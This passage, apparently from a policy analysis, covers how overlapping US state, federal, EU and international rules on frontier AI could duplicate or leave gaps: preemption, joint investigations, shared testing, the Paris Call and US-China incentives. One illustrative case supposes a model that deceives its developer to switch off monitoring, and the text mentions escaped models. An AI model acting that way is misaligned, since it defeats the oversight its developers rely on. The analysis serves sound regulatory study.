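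The SAFE AI Act would do the most to narrow the gap in internal use, because officials would test even prototypes that companies never planned to sell. Most of the Act would take effect only 18 months after enactment, but the government's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a similar requirement would constrain companies only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. If officials could test four models a year and companies built twelve, models would wait in long queues or officials would rush the tests.

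### How preemption can turn duplication into a gap

Suppose a model deceives its developer to switch off monitoring, and this greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe, but nobody is hurt. California, New York and Illinois all require a report. If Congress replaced the state rules with a law that requires a report only after a death or serious injury, the company would no longer have to send three nearly identical reports, but no government would learn what happened.

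The result depends on whether the federal law is a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which they may. The federal rules in this table are invented.

| State rule | Federal rule | With a federal ceiling | With a federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days | 15 days everywhere | 72 hours in New York, 15 days for the federal report |
| Illinois: yearly audit from 2028 | No audit | No audit | Audit in Illinois |
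| Utah: no frontier law | Publish a safety framework | Publish a framework | Publish a framework |

Even a federal law that copied an existing state law could create a gap if it barred states from going further. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a national law should let agencies set safety standards and hold companies to them, which SB 53 does not. If Congress had copied SB 53 in this way, Illinois could not have required audits, and California could not adopt the stricter rules that its expert panel proposed in November 2026. The panel proposed them to fill what Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) describes as a federal oversight "gap".

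A strong federal ceiling could work well at first, since a daily fine of $1 million would deter developers more than the states' penalties do. But it would prevent states from responding if developers found a way around it. Keith reports that Fiefia told a December 2026 debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

A federal floor avoids this but leaves the duplicate state reports in place and adds a federal one. Somebody also has to decide which law is more protective. If a state required reports within 72 hours but only after an injury, and the federal law allowed 15 days but also covered near misses, the state law would be stricter on timing and the federal law on scope.

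Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would displace state laws only where they conflict with the federal one, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. That would remove contradictions within the United States but leave other state rules in place. This may be enough for frontier developers, which can easily afford the repeated paperwork. It would not satisfy the small companies that trade association head Matt Schruers worries about, because their problem is 50 sets of rules on how people use AI.

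No form of preemption resolves conflicts with foreign law. Congress can stop New York from asking for a document, but it can't stop Brussels.

### Prior notice, lead regulators and joint investigations

Securities regulators cooperate under a memorandum that their international organisation, IOSCO, drew up in 2002. It mainly helps one regulator get evidence from another. Yamamoto's *International Enforcement Cooperation in Cases of Cross-Border Market Misconduct* proposes a further clause for cases that matter to several regulators. A regulator that opened such a case would tell the others as promptly as possible. They would then discuss whether to investigate jointly, which regulator should lead, whether one penalty would legally block another, and whether to share a single settlement.

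The Tiger Asia case shows what can happen without such a clause. An American investment firm traded a Chinese bank's shares in Hong Kong on inside information. The American authorities secured a criminal conviction and payments of $44 million. Hong Kong's regulator, whose market had suffered the harm, then dropped its own criminal investigation, because local law forbids prosecuting someone twice. In another insider-trading case, the American and British regulators did not obstruct each other. The American regulator sued the couple accused of leaking information from the United States, while the British regulator charged their relatives and others in Britain.

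For frontier AI, prior notice would help most when the regulator that learns of a problem can't do much about it. An American state that passed everything it found to the EU would add about €54 million to the imaginary company's expected penalty, far more than the state's own fines could. New York's regulator may already send incident reports to other government bodies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California and Illinois would probably need to amend their laws to routinely share such reports with the EU.

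Notice can also cause problems. A company that hears too early can hide evidence. If every regulator acts on the same tip and imposes its full fine, the total can be too high unless they credit fines already paid.

A lead regulator can prevent several teams from questioning the same engineers. In a case like the attack on Hugging Face, an American agency might inspect the laboratory while the Commission examined the effects in Europe. American investigators built on the earlier work of German prosecutors in the Siemens bribery case, which the company settled for more than $1.6 billion.

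Yamamoto opposes giving the lead regulator exclusive power to enforce. The lead might have weak powers, and he cites Finland, whose securities regulator could at one time impose a fine of at most €100. It might also protect a company that employs many local people, as Canada's government tried to do with SNC-Lavalin. If other regulators keep the right to act, they can still do so when the lead delays or drops a case.

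One country's enforcement can also prompt others to act. Yamamoto cites a study in which the odds that a country would bring its first foreign-bribery case were twenty times higher if the United States had already applied its own bribery law there. This correlation may instead arise because countries with more bribery attract more attention from everyone.

### Shared tests and outside assessors

Governments can also test models together. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Joint testing would spare developers the long delay that could result if several governments tested a model one after another.

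But a joint test can miss something that separate tests would catch. If each of four tests has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes are independent, all four will miss it only 0.8% of the time. A single test by the best specialists from all four countries might miss it 10% of the time, about twelve times as often. But if all four governments used the same methods and made the same mistake, their separate tests would miss it 30% of the time, and the joint test would be better. Separate teams testing at the same time with different methods could get most of the benefits of both approaches.

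Joint testing could reduce conflicts between American export orders and European demands for access if the United States agreed in advance to admit certain foreign testers. The Commerce Department could give staff of the AI Office and the British institute a standing licence that stayed in force when the department restricted a model. It would have to trust them with information about dangerous abilities, and could limit the licence to tests on American premises.

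Private assessors could produce findings for several regulators at once. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills both rely on independent verification organisations. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports this approach, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that the government can rely on (Capitol Releases). In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) propose certification and assurance as a layer that could unify different countries' rules. They add that companies currently don't know which firms to hire to check their compliance.

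If assessors compete and companies choose and pay them, a lenient assessor will win more business. If several governments relied on its report, its leniency would affect all of them. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories.

European rules create another obstacle, because the Commission has to consider an outside expert's recent contracts with the developer before appointing that expert to test a model. An assessor the developer hired to satisfy an American law would have such a contract. The Commission could still read the assessor's report, but might want someone else for its own test. Every government would find it easier to accept assessors who were paid by a public fund and assigned by regulators.

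### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

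A company that signs the Paris Call can therefore decide that testing a particular model is not appropriate without breaking its commitment. The promise to share alerts is more useful, because a government that hears about an escaped model can warn its hospitals and banks even if it has no authority over the developer.

California's attorney general could enforce these promises if a company copied them into its published safety framework, though the company's lawyers would probably advise against copying them.

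On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His call is not binding, and governments would still have to negotiate and adopt the framework.

A year is very little time to set up joint oversight of frontier AI. *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* describes how governments have failed since 1947 to create a global system of competition law. National regulators of competition, banking and securities instead built informal networks to exchange ideas, coordinate enforcement and negotiate common standards. A network of AI regulators could start sooner than a treaty, but it could not compel unwilling governments to take part.

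### What would make the United States and China take part

The developers of the most capable models are in the United States and China, so an agreement without those two countries would leave the largest gap. Whether they would join depends partly on how dangerous they think the models are and how much they trust each other.

Suppose each country would gain 8 from releasing a dangerous model, but a release by either would create a risk of catastrophe equivalent to a loss of 9 for each, and a second release would add no further risk. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both release, each loses 1. If only one holds back, it loses 9 and the other loses 1. Neither country would therefore gain by breaking an agreement to hold back if it expected the other to keep it.

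But a government is better off holding back only if it is very confident that its rival will too. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, the government loses 9 × (1 − q) on average by holding back and 1 by releasing, whatever the rival does. Holding back is therefore better only if q is above 8/9, or about 89%. If the government put its loss from a catastrophe at 20, q would only have to be above 40%. If it put the loss at 5, it would release the model however much it trusted its rival.

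Convincing evidence of danger would therefore help, and so would ways to check that the other side was keeping its promises. Governments could count chips in large data centres or let inspectors see training records. Checking how companies use their models internally would be harder, and neither government would want foreign inspectors to learn its companies' secrets. As training becomes cheaper, developers can also do more of it where nobody is watching.

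A country that values being ahead for its own sake gains more from a release, so it needs even more confidence in its rival. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow AI development but opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. If US officials agree with him, they will accept only limits that preserve the American lead, which China has little reason to sign.

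A wider bargain, in which the United States relaxed some controls on chips, might give China a reason to accept inspections. That would also help Chinese developers catch up, so Washington would probably want evidence that the inspections work first. Each side has more to gain from sharing alerts about escaped models, since it would lose little by sending one and could be harmed by the next escape. Some Chinese companies have signed the Seoul commitments, which suggests that joining a voluntary scheme with Western companies is not itself the obstacle.

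### Matching remedies to failures

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting another regulator's documents | Duplication | Under-deterrence, if the regulator also stops checking |
| A federal ceiling | Duplication among states | Gaps, if the federal rule is weaker or narrower |
| A federal floor | Gaps in states without a law | Duplication |
| Prior notice and joint investigation | Under-deterrence from undetected violations; repeated inquiries | Over-deterrence, if every regulator imposes its full fine |
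| Joint tests and shared assessors | Delay and repeated tests | Gaps, if everyone relies on the same mistaken result |
| A standing licence for foreign testers | Conflicts between export orders and inspections | The risk that dangerous information leaks |
| An international agreement with inspections | Gaps between countries | Over-deterrence, if its limits are too strict and hard to change |

The order in which governments adopt these remedies matters. If the EU had recognised American rules in 2026, it would have relied on laws with tiny fines and no safety standards of their own. If Congress first set a federal floor that covered internal use and carried serious penalties, the states could accept a single federal incident report, and the EU could accept more of the American documents, with much less risk of creating a gap. The standing licence for foreign testers doesn't depend on these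 steps, and the Commerce Department could issue it before the next emergency order.
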